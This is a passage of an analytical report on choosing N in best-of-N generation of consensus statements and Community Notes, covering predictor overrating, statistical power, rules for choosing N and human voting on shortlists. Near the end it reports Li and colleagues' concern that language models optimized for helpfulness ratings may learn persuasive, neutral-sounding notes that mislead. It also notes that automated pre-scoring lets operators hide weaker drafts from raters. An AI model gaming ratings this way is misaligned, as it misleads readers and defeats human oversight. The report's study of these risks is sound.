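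The pool should be considerably larger than the largest N being studied. When N equals the pool size, the estimate for each question depends on a single candidate. With 100 candidates and N = 16, the top candidate has a weight of 16% and the top 30 together have 99.8%, so rating the other 70 would barely change the estimate. A designer could save money by having people rate only the top ten and a random nine of the other 90, then multiplying the weight of each randomly chosen candidate by ten. The curve would be noisier but still right on average.

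For the Schulze method, the designer can draw many random lists from the pool, rerun the simulated election on each and average the winners' ratings. Sorting once doesn't work, because the winner of a short list can depend on which other candidates are on it.

### Separating selection from general bias

In the example, the gap is 0.40 at N = 1, where there is no selection, so the predictor overrates ordinary candidates by that much. Selection therefore accounts for 1.20 of the 1.60 gap at N = 5. This subtraction isn't possible for the Supernotes experiment because it had no ratings of random candidates on the same posts.

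A better experiment would have people rate a few randomly chosen candidates along with the winners at, say, N = 4, 16 and 64, without telling them which is which. The order should be random because, as Li and Bakker point out, what people learn from one note on a post may affect how they rate the next.

The predictions and ratings should concern the same people, because any difference between two populations will look like prediction error. The aggregation rule must also be the same for both. Under the minimum rule, the number of people matters too, because the lowest of 50 ratings will usually be lower than the lowest of five. For Community Notes scores, notes must have about the same number of ratings, because the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

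The results should include each group's predicted and actual approval separately, because an average can hide a large overestimate for one group.

### How many ratings would it take?

Gao and colleagues used a gold model partly because measuring small effects takes many human labels. Li and Bakker's data allow a rough estimate of how many are needed for fact-checking notes. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), their model gives a standard deviation of 0.196 between notes and 0.304 for the variation left in individual ratings after accounting for the note and the rater.

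Suppose ten people rate both the winner at N = 16 and the winner at N = 100 on each post. Their differences in leniency then cancel out. For an 80% chance of detecting an average decline of 0.02 at the 5% significance level, the experiment needs about

7.85 × (2 × 0.196² + 2 × 0.304² / 10) / 0.02² ≈ 1,870 posts

which means about 37,000 ratings. A decline of 0.05 would take about 300 posts and 6,000 ratings. An experiment with 20 people and 40 posts, the size of the Supernotes follow-up, could reliably detect only a decline of about 0.13.

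These figures are probably too high, because the 0.196 includes differences between posts, and two notes by the same system on the same post should be more alike. Halving it reduces the requirement for detecting a decline of 0.02 to about 740 posts and 15,000 ratings. The original 1,870 posts would have to rise to about 2,230 to give the same chance of detecting the decline within each political side, with five raters from each.

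Adding posts is more efficient than adding raters. With one rater from each side, the experiment would need about 3,300 posts but only 13,000 ratings.

Language models are poor substitutes for human raters here, although they would cost much less. *GitSearch* (2026), which describes a system for writing Community Notes, compared GPT-5.2's helpfulness scores with human ratings of 300 notes and found a rank correlation of 0.449. The researchers used the model for diagnosis and relied on people for their main conclusions. A model judge could also miss the decline if it made the same errors as the predictor.

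### Rules for choosing N

Choosing the N with the highest measured approval is itself a selection from noisy scores. If actual approval is the same at N = 4, 16 and 64, and each estimate has an independent error of 0.05, the highest estimate will be about 0.04 too high on average. The designer should therefore choose N on one set of questions and measure approval at that N on another. The same applies to tuning methods such as HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues.

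Curves are often flat near the peak, so the exact maximum matters little. A sensible rule is to take the smallest N whose approval is within one standard error of the highest. A smaller N takes less compute and makes it less likely that a statement is selected because the predictor overrated it. In the five-candidate example, N = 2 and N = 3 are equally good, so the designer would choose 2.

The best N also depends on how the designer weighs the groups. Suppose an experiment gives these invented averages:

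| N | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.40 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.85 |
| 16 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.90 |
| 64 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.80 |

The mean is highest at N = 16, but the less satisfied group does best at N = 4. At N = 64, selection has helped only the first group. N = 4 is the better choice for a system meant to bridge a divide, because going to 16 raises the first group's score by 0.2 points but lowers the second group's.

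If the language model, the predictor or the kind of question changes, the designer should measure the curve again.

### Letting people vote on a shortlist

Even the best N only makes the winner good on average. A system could instead generate many candidates, use the predictor to pick the top few, and let people decide among them.

In the normal model with 100 candidates, the predictor's first choice has an average actual approval of 1.77. If people accurately rate its top two and the system shows the one they prefer, the average rises to about 2.1. Rating the top five raises it to about 2.3, and rating all 100 would raise it to 2.51.

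A vote can also correct errors that all the predictors in an ensemble share. In the earlier example with a familiar statement, an overrated one and a new compromise, the compromise ranked second with and without the uncertainty penalty. A vote on the top two would have selected it either way.

But people's ratings are noisy too. If five candidates are equally good and ten people rate each, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between individual ratings, the winner's mean rating will be about 0.55 points too high on average. Estimating its approval among the wider public therefore requires new ratings.

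Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose a similar division of labor for fact-checking. Both people and language models may write notes, but only people rate them, and the usual algorithm uses those ratings to select which notes to show. The researchers argue that trust in Community Notes depends on who evaluates the notes, not who writes them.

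X has adopted much of this arrangement. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 notes by 24 automated accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. Contributors' ratings gave 18.0% of them "helpful" status, more than double the rate for notes by people. But X also lets developers have a draft scored automatically before they submit it, with a limit of 90 requests every 15 minutes. An operator could score dozens of drafts and submit only the best, so human raters would never see the others.

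### What a vote cannot recover

People cannot choose a statement that the predictor has already discarded. Suppose the predictor had scored the new compromise at 4.5, below the familiar statement's 4.8. A shortlist of two would have left it out, and people would have chosen the familiar statement, with actual approval of 4.7. The gap would be only 0.1, and no one could tell from the ratings that both groups would have preferred a different statement.

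N still matters. In the earlier example, one candidate in 200 was of average quality but got the top score. Among 1,000 candidates, there is a 56% chance of at least five such candidates. They would fill a shortlist of five, so the vote could only pick an average statement.

The shortlist therefore shouldn't consist only of the highest-scoring candidates. Li and colleagues suggest grouping nearly identical notes and choosing a small, diverse set for people to rate. This would keep five versions of one idea from filling the shortlist. Adding a random candidate would also help, mostly by providing ratings for the curve in N. If the predictor has discarded 95 candidates, each has only about a 1% chance of being the one picked at random.

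Li and colleagues also propose training language models on predicted ratings from different kinds of users. They warn that simply maximizing the predicted score would produce safe, bland notes. Training can therefore narrow the choice before any shortlist exists, leaving people with only bland notes to choose from.

How the system presents the shortlist matters too. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models an algorithm that narrows a set of options and a person who makes the final choice. If the two are equally accurate and make independent errors, showing the person two options gives a better chance of picking the best one than either would have alone. The person can even gain from a somewhat less accurate algorithm. But if the person treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth and then adds errors of their own, the result is always worse than the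 algorithm's first choice. A ballot should therefore list the statements in random order without their scores. The model assumes one correct ranking, but members of a divided group disagree about which statement is best, so it supports this advice better than it supports any particular shortlist length.

### The cost of asking people each time

Choosing N from a measured curve requires many ratings once, while voting on a shortlist requires a smaller number for every question. If 20 people rate five statements, that is 100 ratings, so the 37,000 in the estimate above would be enough for about 370 votes. A town deciding a few questions a year would clearly need fewer ratings if it voted. A platform that handles thousands of posts may have to reserve votes for the most important ones.

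Voting also takes time. Research reviewed in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) shows that a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. On 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note ever reached "helpful" status. In simulations cited in the review, a small share of poor raters kept helpful notes from appearing. More automated notes could lengthen the delays by spreading raters' attention more thinly. To ease the load, Li and colleagues suggest reusing notes that people have already approved when the same claim appears in another post, but a note that people liked on one post may be unnecessary on the next.

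People can also approve of a note that is false. Li and colleagues worry that language models optimized for helpfulness ratings will learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that mislead. Neither a vote nor a measured gap would reveal the problem, because the readers' approval would be real. Li and colleagues suggest having one model attack a note and another defend it before people rate it, which might expose a false claim but would make each rating take longer.
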